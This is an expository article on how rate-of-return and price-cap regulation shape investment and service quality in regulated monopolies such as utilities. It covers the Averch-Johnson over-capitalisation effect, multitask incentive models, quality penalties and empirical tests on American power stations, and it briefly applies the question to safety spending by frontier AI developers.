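# Rate-of-return and price-cap regulation and the quality of service in regulated monopolies

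## How regulators set the price of a monopoly

A regulated monopoly is a company that has a market to itself and whose prices a public authority controls. Most are utilities that own a district's electricity wires, gas pipes, water mains or sewers or, for much of the twentieth century, its telephone lines. Customers cannot switch to another company if the service is poor, so the monopoly's spending on repairs, spare capacity and safety depends a good deal on how the regulator sets its price.

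Regulators set a monopoly's price in two main ways. Under rate-of-return (or cost-of-service) regulation, the price covers the company's approved costs plus an allowed return on its capital. Under a price cap, the price may rise each year by inflation less a fixed percentage until the regulator next resets it, regardless of the company's actual costs. Critics of rate-of-return regulation say it leads companies to spend too much on reliability, while critics of price caps say they lead companies to spend too little. The choice between them now matters for artificial intelligence because training the most capable general-purpose models requires a huge investment before it brings in any revenue, and few companies can afford it. If one of these frontier AI developers became a regulated near-monopoly, the rule that set its prices would also affect how much it spent on safety.

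### Why one supplier, and why a controlled price

Paul Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, an economist at MIT, defines a natural monopoly by its costs: one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Write C(q) for the cost of producing an output q. The condition is that

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for any way of splitting the total output Q among several firms. In the simplest case a firm pays a fixed cost F for its network and then c for each unit it delivers. One firm serves the market for F + cQ. Two firms need two networks, and the bill comes to 2F + cQ. The average cost of a unit, F/q + c, keeps falling as a firm grows, so the bigger firm can undercut the smaller one.

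A single firm can be the cheapest way to supply a market even where its average cost is rising. In one of Joskow's examples, the cost function is C = 1 + q², so average cost falls up to an output of 1 and rises afterwards. One firm is still cheaper than two up to an output of about 1.41 (the square root of 2), because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost of 1 again.

An unregulated natural monopolist can charge far more than its costs. Antitrust law is a poor remedy, as Joskow explains, because American law does not forbid a company to hold a monopoly, and a rival would have to duplicate the network. So governments control the price. They cannot push it down to marginal cost, c, because the company would never recover its fixed cost, F, and nobody who foresaw this would build the network. American law also protects a utility's opportunity to recover its "reasonable" costs. *The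 Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission* (Joskow, 2024) cites the Supreme Court's 1944 *Hope Natural Gas* judgment, which required the resulting rates to be just and reasonable but left the method to the regulator.

### The two rules in numbers

Cost-of-service regulation starts from a sum:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × asset base

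The asset base (called the "rate base" in the United States) is the value of the company's capital on which the regulator allows a return. Depreciation gradually repays that capital to investors as the equipment wears out, and the return pays them for having their money tied up in the meantime. For example, a company with an asset base of 1,000, an allowed return of 6%, depreciation of 40 and running costs of 100 would earn a return of 60 and have an allowed revenue of 200. The regulator sets the price by dividing the allowed revenue by expected sales.

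A price cap replaces the yearly sum with a formula, which Joskow (2008), in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks*, writes as

p₁ = p₀ (1 + RPI − X)

Here p₀ is the starting price, RPI is inflation (after Britain's Retail Prices Index) and X is a percentage the regulator sets in advance. With inflation at 5% and X at 3%, the price may rise by up to 2%. A revenue cap limits the company's total revenue in the same way. For simplicity, suppose inflation equals X and sales stay level, so the capped company keeps collecting 200 a year.

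Now the company finds a way to do the same work for 10 less.

| | Before | After, cost-of-service | After, price cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Depreciation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Revenue | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Left for investors | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Under the textbook version of cost-of-service regulation, customers get the whole saving, and investors gain nothing from the managers' reorganisation of the company. Under the price cap, investors keep the whole saving. Customers would also pay for an overrun of 10 under cost-of-service regulation, while investors would pay for it under the cap.

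The cap therefore moves risk as well as reward onto the company, sometimes more risk than it can bear. In *Price-cap regulation* (2002), the Oxford economist Simon Cowan gives the example of California's electricity distributors, which in 2000 and 2001 had to buy all their power on the spot market and sell it at a capped retail price. When the spot price rose far above the cap, they quickly went bankrupt. The usual protection is cost pass-through, a rule that adds a given cost to customers' bills as the company incurs it. Cowan thinks this is compatible with a price cap as long as the company has no control over the cost.

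Equipment differs from running costs because the company earns a return on it. Suppose investors would accept a 5% return, the regulator allows 6%, and the company buys 100 of extra equipment that will last 25 years. Under cost-of-service regulation, the asset base rises to 1,100, and in the first year customers pay 6 more in return and 4 more in depreciation. Investors needed only 5 of that 6, so they gain 1 in the first year and about 13 over the life of the equipment, as its value declines. They gain this whether or not anyone needed the equipment. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson built their 1962 theory of over-investment on this gap between the allowed return and the return investors need. People in the trade call the result gold-plating, meaning spending more on equipment or reliability than customers would pay for, because the spending earns a return. If the true cost of capital were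 7%, investors would instead lose money on new equipment.

A capped company that buys the same equipment in mid-period gets no extra revenue, and it bears 4 of depreciation and 5 of financing cost each year until the regulator next resets the price. If the regulator allowed for the purchase when setting the cap, the company collects the money whether or not it buys, so it is 9 a year better off for as long as it delays, unless the regulator later takes the difference back. Joskow notes that regulators base price caps partly on forecasts of the capital a company will need, so this second case is common.

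### The time between price reviews

Regulators set the starting price p₀ at price reviews ("rate cases" in the United States), and they hold new reviews to reset it because a cap that was never revised would drift far from costs. At a review, the regulator looks at the company's costs and usually passes past savings on to customers. In the example, a company that cuts its costs by 10 a year at the start of a five-year cap keeps 50 in total. After that, its revenue drops to 190 and customers get the saving. A company that makes the same cut at the start of the fifth year keeps only 10, so it has some reason to wait until the review is over.

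A price cap that is reset every year is almost indistinguishable from cost-of-service regulation. Cowan reported intervals between reviews of four or five years in Britain and about two in the United States. He doubted that very long intervals would be credible, because if a regulator promised to leave a price alone for twenty years, both sides would expect it to step in as soon as a large problem arose.

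Cost-of-service regulation can also work like a price cap when rate reviews are infrequent. Joskow found that about a third of the American electric utilities he studied had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had just one. Between reviews, the price stayed where the last one had set it, so a utility that cut its costs kept the savings. Alfred Kahn, whose *The Economics of Regulation* was the standard work on the subject, regarded the delay between reviews as a "positive advantage" of the system.

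Two differences remain, in when prices are reviewed and in who starts the review. Under a price cap, the regulator commits to a review date and cannot change the cap in the second year of five, even if it learns that the company is making far more than anyone forecast. Under the older American practice, the date was open and the utility usually filed for the review, typically when inflation, interest rates or new investment had pushed its earnings below what it expected. It could therefore keep its gains in good years and ask for higher prices in bad ones, which was more comfortable for it than a cap.

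### Littlechild's report on British Telecom

The RPI-X price cap came from advice prepared in a hurry for the British government. In 1982 ministers announced they would sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. The Department of Industry proposed maximum and minimum rates of return for BT. Alan Walters, Margaret Thatcher's economic adviser, pointed to the American record with such regulation and instead wanted a profits levy tied to output. The industry secretary asked Stephen Littlechild, a professor at Birmingham, to evaluate the rival plans.

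Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that his draft of 17 December 1982 recommended neither rate-of-return regulation nor a price cap. Three weeks later he and another economist, Michael Beesley, concluded that a price cap would be better than a variant of rate-of-return regulation, although they disliked price controls. That left him a week to write it up. He took the formula from the "Buzby Bond", a plan to raise private money for BT while the state still owned it, under which BT was to keep its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. BT's financial advisers had suggested the idea, and Littlechild thought BT would find it hard to object.

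Littlechild's report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983), applied the cap to a basket of services where competition was not imminent, mainly line rentals and local calls. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the minister responsible, Kenneth Baker, told the House of Commons on the day of publication that the government accepted the approach and that Littlechild saw the cap as a safeguard until competition developed. Choosing X took about another 15 months. At one point the Treasury wanted between 3 and 5, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They settled on 3 after adding long-distance calls to the basket.

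Beesley and Littlechild wrote in 1983 that such a cap "holds the fort" until competition arrives and does not suit industries where competition is not expected. But by 1986 Littlechild was recommending it for water supply, as simpler than rate-of-return regulation and less prone to cost-plus incentives. The government went on to cap gas, airports, water and electricity. Littlechild had hoped that regulators could choose X without calculating a rate of return. But in 1987 the Department of Transport set X for the British Airports Authority by forecasting its revenues, running costs and investment and checking a list of financial ratios. Littlechild now writes that he underestimated how hard it would be to set X independently of the rate of return.

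### Why real regimes are hybrids

Economists generally attribute the saying "All regulation is incentive regulation" to Kahn, though Joskow, who puts it at the head of his 2024 article, could not find where Kahn said it. It means that every rule for setting a price gives the company reasons to do some things and avoid others, so regimes cannot be divided into those with incentives and those without. Joskow calls the usual choice between cost-of-service and incentive regulation a false dichotomy. His best evidence is a 550-page order that the Massachusetts regulator issued in 2022 to revise a multi-year plan for NSTAR, the electricity company that serves Boston. A little over 100 pages dealt with the plan itself, and the rest covered the ordinary cost-of-service accounting needed to set the plan's starting revenue.

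A few American utilities come close to the textbook version. Under a "formula rate", the price follows the company's actual costs each year, with no wait and little scrutiny. Critics of Alabama Power complained in 2013 that it had gone 30 years on such a plan without a contested hearing. Joskow considers formula rates worse for efficiency than ordinary cost-of-service regulation, because they remove the delay that gives companies some reason to cut costs.

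Cowan's model shows why a regulator might choose a rule between a pure price cap and a price that follows cost exactly. Let the price be p = a + bc, where c is the company's observed cost and the regulator chooses a and b. The price does not depend on cost when b = 0, as under a pure cap, and equals cost when a = 0 and b = 1. At b = 0.5, a cost saving of 10 lowers the price by 5 and leaves 5 with the company. Managers' effort to cut costs is (1 − b)/φ, where φ measures how fast further effort becomes burdensome, so effort falls as b rises.

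That seems to argue for b = 0. But the regulator does not know how much of the company's cost is unavoidable, and it has to set a pure cap high enough to keep even an unlucky, high-cost company in business. An ordinary company then pockets the difference. Cowan's best value of b is

b = φ (1 − α)(θ̄ − E[θ])

where α is the weight that the regulator gives to profits compared with customers' bills, θ̄ is the highest unavoidable cost the company might face and E[θ] is the average one. A pure cap comes out best if the regulator cares as much about a pound of profit as about a pound off the bill (α = 1), if it knows the company's costs, or if effort costs the managers nothing. None of these is likely to describe a real utility and its regulator.

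### Power cuts and rare accidents

This arithmetic assumes that the company saves its 10 by working more efficiently, but it could also save 10 by lowering quality. Littlechild saw this danger in 1983 but thought that listing every relevant aspect of quality would be too difficult. He suggested a general clause in BT's licence committing it to maintain quality. Almost twenty years later, Cowan judged that quality had not suffered much in practice. The only British exception he named was the railways, and he was unsure whether the price cap was the cause.

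Much depends on the kind of quality being regulated. Power cuts happen every week somewhere on a large network, so a regulator can count the interruptions and the minutes customers spend without supply, and compare them with last year's. It can then attach a quality payment, a reward or penalty in the company's allowed revenue that depends on the result. If a company spends too little on tree-cutting, its figures will worsen fairly soon.

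A gas explosion or a dam failure gives no such signal. Suppose a company under a five-year cap saves 10 a year by halving its pipeline inspections, and this doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. The company keeps the 50 it saves over the five years. The chance of no disaster in that time falls from 99.5% to 99%, so the accident record will almost certainly look the same whether or not the company made the cut. Unless the regulator checks the inspections, safety of this kind is unmeasured quality, a part of the service that the regulator does not observe or does not pay for. Under textbook cost-of-service regulation, the company would gain nothing by cutting inspections, but it would also have no financial reason to add inspectors, because their wages, unlike a new pipe, earn no return.

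## What economic theory predicts for quality under each price rule

A company under rate-of-return regulation earns its profit on capital, so the rule's effect on quality depends on whether better service requires equipment or labour. A company under a price cap profits from better service only if customers buy more in response, and most utility customers buy hardly any more when service improves.

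### Too much capital under an allowed return

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a monopoly that wants as much profit as the regulator will let it earn, and applied the model to American telephone and telegraph service. The company uses capital K, on which investors need a return r, and labour L at a wage w. Its revenue R(K, L) depends on how much of each it uses. The regulator limits the return on capital to s, which is higher than r but lower than an unregulated monopoly would earn:

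R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK

A company at this limit earns (s − r)K more than its investors require. This profit is proportional to its capital, so the company wants as much capital as it can hold while still earning s on all of it.

Suppose that r is 5% and that a company with K of equipment and the best number of workers for it has 2√K left each year after paying wages.

| Allowed return | Capital the company chooses | Yearly return on the last unit of capital | Profit beyond what investors need |
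|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 6% | 1,111 | 3% | 11.1 |
| 5.5% | 1,322 | 2.75% | 6.6 |

An unregulated company buys equipment until the last unit just pays for itself, but a company under rate-of-return regulation buys more, because equipment that brings in 3% still adds to the capital on which it is allowed to earn 6%.

The general result comes from maximising profit, R − wL − rK, subject to the limit. If R_K and R_L are the extra revenue from one more unit of capital and of labour, the company's best choice satisfies

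R_L = w

R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the profit the company would gain if the regulator relaxed the limit by one unit. The company hires workers until the last one adds only enough revenue to cover the wage, as any profitable company would, but it treats capital as cheaper than it is. In the 6% row λ is two-thirds, so the company buys equipment as if investors required a return of only 3%. It therefore uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way to produce the same output.

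The problem grows as the regulator lowers s towards r, because a company that has to show a lower return can hold more equipment, as the table shows. The university lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* list the belief that it shrinks among the common mistakes about the model. The company stops caring how much capital it has only when s equals r exactly, since it then makes no extra profit.

The company in the model also does not buy equipment and leave it idle, because productive equipment lets it carry more capital than useless equipment would. Joskow points out that this bias towards capital is different from the slack management that worries policymakers and that studies of privatisation have found. He also questions Averch and Johnson's assumptions that prices follow costs continuously and that the regulator knows nothing about the company except its cost of capital. Delays between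 reviews make the bias smaller. In his judgement, attempts to confirm the effect in utilities' accounts have not been particularly successful.

The model does not include quality, so the effect on quality depends on how a company produces it. A spare transformer, a second power line into a town and a larger reservoir are all capital, and a company that counts capital as cheap will buy more of them. Tree-cutting, leak surveys and answering the telephone are mostly labour, which earns no return. Where the company has a choice, it would rather replace an old pole than inspect the pole more often. Theory therefore predicts too much spare capacity under rate-of-return regulation but gives no reason to expect better inspection.

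### Quality at a fixed price

A monopoly can provide the wrong level of quality even when its price is unregulated. Suppose an improvement costs 5 a year per customer and is worth 8 a year to the average customer, but only 3 to the customer closest to giving up the service. The company can raise its price by only 3 without losing customers, so it will not make the improvement, even though customers as a group value it at more than it costs. If the customer closest to leaving valued quality more than the average customer did, the company would provide too much.

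Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed the problem to prices, which reflect what quality is worth to customers who are undecided about buying, but not what it is worth to those who would buy anyway. A regulator therefore has to find out the average value for itself. Regulators try to do this with surveys, complaints and comparisons between companies, but the value is difficult to determine, according to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service*, an online reference work for regulators.

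With a fixed price the company cannot add even the 3. Suppose it has a million customers, each paying 100 a year and each costing 90 to serve. The improvement costs 5 million a year, is worth 8 million to customers and attracts 10,000 new ones. The company would spend 5 million to earn an extra 100,000. In general, it improves quality only until

(price − cost of serving one more customer) × extra customers = cost of the improvement

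for the last small improvement it makes. At that point, a slightly better service would leave its profit about the same, while existing customers would get the benefit at no extra charge. Some further improvement is therefore always worth having, and quality stays below the best level for that price. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, find this result in a footnote to Spence's article and note that others have used it to justify regulating quality as well as price.

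The formula also suggests that a tighter cap further weakens the incentive to invest in quality, because it reduces the profit on each extra customer. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole write in *Competition in Telecommunications* (2000) that "Price-cap regulation is about constraining margins." Weisman's *Price Regulation and Quality* (2002) quotes them and derives the same result formally. In his model, a company invests less in quality as the regulator lowers the cap, provided that certain side effects are small.

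A lower price brings in new customers, and if they care a great deal about service, the company may improve it despite the thinner margin. Sheshinski (1976) extended Spence's analysis to regulators who control price, quantity or quality. According to Ovaere's *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility* (2017), Sheshinski found that a price cap can raise or lower quality, depending on whether quality and quantity are complements or substitutes. The results of Laffont and Tirole's 1993 model depend on the same condition.

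Theory predicts that a capped company's quality will fall short of the best level at the regulated price, but not that the company will provide the worst service it can get away with. Brennan (2018) makes this prediction in *Inducing Optimal Quality Under Price Caps*, a study of postal services. He takes it from the work of David Sappington, whose survey *Regulating Service Quality* (2005) covers research on electricity, telephones and water.

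Price regulation may also benefit customers even if it lowers quality. In *The Effects of Price Regulation in Contracting out Transport Services*, Kidokoro (2003) considered a local government that hires a company to run its public transport. When the government controls the fare, the service gets worse, but fares fall, people travel more and passengers are better off on balance.

Spence thought that rate-of-return regulation might be attractive where quality can vary, which makes sense when quality comes from equipment. A company that gains little from better service will provide too little of it, while a company that earns a return on its assets will buy too much equipment, and the two errors may partly cancel out. They do not cancel out when quality comes from inspections or repairs.

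### Investment, effort and reputation

Kidokoro (2002), in *The effects of regulatory reform on quality*, distinguished quality that comes from investment from quality that comes from effort. Ovaere reports the result that a price cap lowers quality from investment and raises quality from effort. A capped company has little reason to build a new railway line or water main, but its managers work harder to save money, and some of that work also improves the service. For instance, organising repair crews well may both save money and restore supplies sooner.

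Kidokoro's *Regulatory Reform and the Congestion of Urban Railways* simulates a move from rate-of-return regulation to a price cap for Japan's crowded commuter railways. In the simulation, the railways run more efficiently but have substantially less capacity, and society ends up worse off because the loss from crowding exceeds the gain in efficiency.

Reputation can also protect quality if the company sells something else in a competitive market. Weisman's example is the American local telephone company, which had a capped price for local calls but competed for long-distance, mobile and internet customers. People who waited weeks for a line repair might well buy their mobile service elsewhere, a risk that a company selling only piped water does not face. In his model, the company invests more in the quality of its monopoly service as the regulator allows it further into the competitive market.

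### Penalties that can backfire

One remedy for poor service is to fine a company that misses a quality benchmark. Weisman's analysis shows that the effect depends on how the regulator calculates the fine.

Suppose a company has revenue of 200 a year and a 50% chance of missing the benchmark, in which case it forfeits 10% of its revenue. An improvement would raise its revenue by 10 and reduce the chance of missing the benchmark to 48%. Expected revenue would rise from 190 to 199.92, a gain of 9.92, compared with 10 if there were no penalty. The penalty would therefore lead the company to reject the improvement if it cost 9.95. The improvement makes the penalty less likely but also larger, because the company would forfeit 10% of the extra revenue too.

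This happens only if customers buy noticeably more when service improves. If revenue stayed at 200, the same improvement would be worth nothing to the company without the penalty and 0.4 with it, so the penalty would work as intended. Setting the penalty as a share of revenue is therefore safer for an electricity network than for a telephone company. Weisman notes that only Idaho and Oregon tried revenue sharing, a broader scheme with a similar weakness, for telephone companies, and that both gave it up because of service quality problems.

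A penalty set as a share of profit always increases investment in quality in his model, because money spent on quality reduces the profit at risk. But the company also expects to keep less of any saving, so it puts less effort into cutting costs. Many jurisdictions limit the fine by law, and once it reaches that limit, raising the percentage has no further deterrent effect.

Weisman prefers publicity, where the regulator tells customers on a website or in a leaflet with the bill whether the company has met its benchmarks. He finds that this encourages investment in quality without weakening the incentive to cut costs. But his result assumes that good news increases the company's revenue and bad news reduces it, which is plausible for telephones but much less so for sewer service, where customers cannot leave the company.

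### Two tasks and one company

These models treat quality mainly as something the company buys, but it also takes managers' attention, which they could spend on cutting costs instead. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), a paper on employment, is the standard treatment of this problem. It starts from the puzzle that employers often pay a fixed wage when economic theory recommends rewarding results. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a fixed wage can be right even when the employer has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay, because a worker with several tasks will concentrate on the ones that are rewarded.

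A simple version of the model fits a regulated company. Let e₁ be its effort to cut costs and e₂ its effort to maintain quality. It receives b₁ for each unit of cost-cutting and b₂ for each unit of quality, and the burden of its efforts is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far work on one task makes the other harder. The company increases each effort until the last unit is as burdensome as it is rewarding, which means that e₁ + γe₂ = b₁ and e₂ + γe₁ = b₂. Solving the two equations gives

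e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂)/(1 − γ²)

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁)/(1 − γ²)

as long as neither comes out negative. A higher reward for cutting costs therefore reduces the effort on quality, even though the reward for quality has not changed. With γ = 0.5 the results are:

| Reward for cutting costs, b₁ | Reward for quality, b₂ | Effort on costs, e₁ | Effort on quality, e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
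| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Going from the first row to the second is like replacing rate-of-return regulation with a price cap and doing nothing about quality. The company then puts almost all its effort into cutting costs. In the third row, the regulator has also raised the reward for quality, and the company divides its effort equally between costs and quality.

The result depends on γ being positive. If γ were zero, the company could cut costs without neglecting quality, and a price cap would do no harm. If γ were negative, as in Kidokoro's case of effort that serves both purposes, a stronger cost incentive would raise quality. Real companies can probably save money in some ways that improve quality and in others that reduce it. Keeping good records of where the pipes are saves money and prevents accidents, whereas employing fewer inspectors saves money but makes accidents more likely.

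### Paying for quality or weakening the cost incentive

The model offers a regulator two ways to protect quality: it can raise b₂ or lower b₁.

To raise b₂, the regulator must attach a quality payment to something it can measure. Ovaere works out how large the payment should be. In his scheme, the company bears a fraction b_C of any cost above a norm set by the regulator and earns a fraction b_q of the value customers place on any quality above another norm. The company chooses the right quality only when the two fractions are equal. If b_C = 0.5 and b_q = 1, for example, the company pays only 5 towards an improvement that costs 10. If customers value the improvement at 8, the company earns 8 and goes ahead, although the improvement costs more than it is worth.

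The cost and quality fractions often differ in practice. Ovaere lists both as 0.6 for Norwegian electricity networks and 1 for Dutch electricity distribution. He puts the cost fraction at about 0.5 for British electricity networks and 0.3 for Australian ones, with a quality fraction of 1 for each. By his reasoning, an Australian network would keep improving reliability until the last improvement cost more than three times what customers thought it was worth. This assumes that the regulator has measured quality properly and knows what customers would pay for it, and it applies only to quality that earns a payment.

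He also finds that both fractions should be below 1 because the regulator does not know the company's costs, which is much the same reason Cowan rejected a pure price cap. If the regulator values a pound of profit as much as half a pound off the bill, and its uncertainty is 40% either way, his formula gives 0.5 for both fractions.

When a regulator rewards quality, the measure it uses matters as much as the size of the payment. Kidokoro's *Rate-of-return and Price-cap Regulations for Congested Urban Railways* compares two price caps designed to reduce crowding on trains. Tying the cap to measured congestion reduces crowding and preserves the railway's full incentive to cut costs. Tying it to the railway's investment also reduces crowding but distorts its effort to cut costs. Rewarding results is therefore better than rewarding spending when the results can be measured.

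Often there is not. Telephone regulators can count dropped calls and water regulators can measure contaminants, but Pflum gives medical treatment as a case where even quality that a regulator can see may be hard to define or measure. Gas pipeline safety has a similar problem, because the accidents that would reveal it are so rare. If b₂ cannot rise, the regulator can only lower b₁. How far it should do so follows from the same model. Suppose that a unit of cost-cutting is worth 1 to the public and a unit of quality is worth v. Setting aside how much profit the company makes, and as long as the company does some of both, the best reward for cutting costs is

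b₁ = 1 − γ(v − b₂)

If the regulator can pay the full value of quality, so that b₂ = v, it can leave the cost incentive b₁ at full strength. If b₂ is fixed at 0.5 and γ is 0.5, the best b₁ is 0.75 when quality is worth as much as cost savings and 0.25 when it is worth twice as much. At 0.25, the company puts no effort into cutting costs. The case for a weak cost incentive is therefore strongest where the regulator cannot measure quality and quality is very valuable, as when poor quality could lead to a disaster.

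Regulators can weaken the incentive to cut quality under a price cap in several ways. One is earnings sharing, which Sappington (2000), in *Price Regulation and Incentives*, illustrates with a typical telephone plan. The company keeps everything it earns up to a 14% return, half of what it earns between 14% and 16%, and nothing above that. At a 15% return, it therefore keeps only half of what it saves by skimping on repairs, whereas under a pure cap it would keep all of it. Frequent price reviews also weaken the incentive. Cost pass-through can target particular costs. If it covers inspections, the company gains nothing by cutting them but still gains by economising on its offices.

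All of these remove a reason to neglect quality without giving the company a reason to provide it. If b₂ is zero, the company makes no effort on quality in this model, however small b₁ is. These remedies therefore work only if the company has some other motive to provide quality, such as its engineers' professional pride, the threat of prosecution or the fear of paying damages after an accident. Where those motives are weak, a regulator has to prescribe the work and check that the company has done it.

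If the company also has a third task that earns no reward, such as inspecting pipes, paying it for fewer interruptions draws effort away from that task, just as the incentive to cut costs does. Thanacoody (2022), a doctoral thesis, finds a similar trade-off for a water company under a price cap, which has to choose between reducing leakage and providing good service when demand responds little enough to price.

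### What the record should show if the theory is right

If these models describe real companies, utilities whose allowed return exceeds their cost of capital should own too much equipment and have more spare capacity than their customers would pay for, but their inspections and repairs should be no better than those of other utilities.

A move to a price cap without quality payments should reduce investment in quality, and a tighter cap should reduce it more. The decline should be smaller where the company also sells in competitive markets, as telephone companies do, and there may be no decline where the same effort cuts costs and improves service. If reliability improved under such a cap, that would be evidence against the simple prediction that caps reduce quality, although it could still fit Kidokoro's version of that prediction.

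Once a regulator starts to pay for quality, theory predicts that the aspects of service it measures will improve, perhaps beyond what customers would pay for, and that the others will stay the same or get worse. The second prediction is harder to test because regulators seldom have data on aspects they don't measure.

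## Whether an allowed return leads to too much investment: American utilities and Australian networks

Most tests of Averch and Johnson's prediction use American power stations, because the Federal Power Commission, the national regulator of the time, published the output, fuel use and construction cost of each one. Three studies from the 1970s found that electricity companies had bought too much equipment, and two did not. Czamanski (1980) reviewed all five and concluded that economists had reached no consensus. Newer work with better data supports the prediction more firmly, but it estimates the extra equipment at a few per cent for each percentage point of excess return.

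### Five tests on power stations

A power station that runs at the lowest possible cost gets as much electricity from the last dollar spent on equipment as from the last dollar spent on fuel. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, checked whether 110 stations met this condition. Leaving out adjustments for a station's size and how heavily it ran, he assumed that a year's output Q depends on equipment K and fuel F as

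Q = A K^α F^β

With this formula, costs are lowest when

yearly cost of equipment ÷ yearly cost of fuel = α ÷ β

For stations built between 1960 and 1966, Courville estimated α at about 0.10 and β at about 0.97. A company that minimised its costs would therefore spend about 11 cents a year on equipment for every dollar spent on fuel. He found statistically significant over-investment at 105 of the 110 stations.

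Robert Spann instead estimated λ, which in Averch and Johnson's model measures how strongly the limit on profit constrains the company and would be zero if regulation had no effect. He got values between 0.50 and 0.68 using data on 35 new stations and, separately, 24 companies.

Craig Petersen tested another prediction of the model, that costs rise as the regulator lowers the allowed return towards the cost of capital. Among stations that had recently expanded, he found that unit costs were about 7% higher in states with a regulatory commission than in states without one, and that equipment made up a larger share of those costs.

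William Boyes used a method similar to Spann's on 60 stations that opened between 1957 and 1964. He estimated the effect of regulation at 0.02, which he could not distinguish from zero. John Fox, the other dissenter in Czamanski's review, studied 28 companies in 1967 and found that they behaved as if they were trying to earn the most revenue their cost of capital allowed, rather than the most profit.

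### What the equipment was for

Derek McKay, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply* (1978) that the studies confirming the effect had misunderstood how power stations work. Much of a station's cost pays for capacity, the ability to meet demand on the busiest day of the year. Adding capacity does not reduce the fuel needed for a given amount of electricity; only equipment that makes the station more efficient does.

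This undermines Courville's test in particular. Burning twice as much fuel produces about twice as much electricity, which is why his β came out close to 1. His α was small because it reflected little more than the somewhat greater efficiency of larger stations. Judged by a ratio of 11 cents to the dollar, almost any station would seem to have too much equipment. When McKay applied the same equation to 29 municipal, federal and Texan stations, α was indistinguishable from zero, which, taken literally, would mean their owners should have spent almost nothing on equipment.

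Petersen's comparison had a simpler flaw. The sample from states without a commission came mainly from Texas, where all seven stations burned only gas, and gas-fired stations are cheaper to build than coal-fired ones. Only 4 of the 46 stations in the regulated states burned gas alone. McKay considered whether regulated companies might have chosen coal as a way of adding equipment, but companies in Louisiana, which had both regulation and plentiful gas, overwhelmingly chose gas too.

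Spann took taxes into account but overlooked that they can offset the bias from regulation. Property and income taxes make equipment more expensive for a utility and so push it towards fuel. After allowing for this offset, McKay found that Spann's results were consistent with no distortion.

He ran his own test of whether companies had spent more on making 39 new stations efficient than they would save in fuel. At the 6 to 8% cost of capital that other researchers had used, he found no sign of overspending, and if anything the stations were not efficient enough. But he had only an imprecise estimate of what efficiency cost, and he could not rule out that companies were building new stations too early and leaving old ones idle. He doubted that anyone would ever settle that question.

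### Power stations that left regulation

In the late 1990s, several American states required utilities to sell their power stations or transfer them to unregulated affiliates, while other states left regulation as it was. Economists could then compare the same station before and after it left regulation. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, matched each station that left regulation with similar stations nearby that stayed regulated, because the price of coal depends heavily on how far it is shipped. Many stations stopped reporting their fuel costs after leaving regulation, but in 2002 the federal Energy Information Administration began to collect fuel prices from them, and Cicala had access to this confidential data.

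The price that deregulated stations paid for coal fell by 12% relative to the price at matched stations, a saving of about a billion dollars a year. Their gas price did not change. Averch and Johnson's theory does not explain this difference, because utilities earn no return on either fuel. Cicala attributes it to what regulators can observe. Gas trades at public prices, so a regulator can see whether a utility has overpaid, but utilities buy coal under confidential contracts and can justify a high price by pointing to the peculiarities of their boilers and location. Regulated utilities recovered whatever they spent on coal, so they had little reason to bargain.

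His evidence on equipment is narrower but bears more directly on the theory. Stations could meet limits on sulphur emissions mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. A scrubber costs around $400 per kilowatt, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal station. Regulated stations were more likely to install scrubbers, while deregulated ones were more likely to change their coal.

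Coal stockpiles provide another test, because a regulated utility can earn a return on the money tied up in them. *Dynamic Regulatory Distortions*, a study of coal purchases at American power stations, found that storing coal effectively cost regulated stations far less than it cost similar stations that sold into the market. It estimated the resulting waste at $1.3 billion a year, or 14% of what the stations spent on coal. But most of the waste came from buying coal at the wrong time rather than from keeping too much of it.

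The recent evidence is mixed. Vitaliano and Stella (2009), in *A Frontier Approach to Testing the Averch-Johnson Hypothesis*, compared 337 generating plants with the most efficient among them. The plants used too much capital relative to fuel, as the theory predicts, but not relative to labour. The theory attributes the excess to the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital, but they found no significant relation between the two.

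### Allowed returns and the size of the network

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) test that gap most directly in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, using four decades of price reviews for the major American electricity and gas utilities. They study the return on equity, the part of the allowed return that goes to shareholders. Regulators have to estimate the return shareholders require because no contract states it. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that regulators allowed between one and five percentage points more than shareholders required, depending on the assumptions.

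They then compared each utility with itself from one review to the next. When the gap widened by one percentage point, the utility's capital grew by an extra 2 to 4%. For a utility with $10 billion of equipment, that is another $200 million to $400 million. In their 2025 draft, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis put the figure at 3 to 4% and traced the growth mainly to local distribution networks. As the theory predicts, they found no increase in total operating costs.

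In the draft, excess returns cost customers $7.2 billion a year. Most of that, $6.2 billion, came from paying too high a return on existing equipment, and the extra equipment added only about $1 billion.

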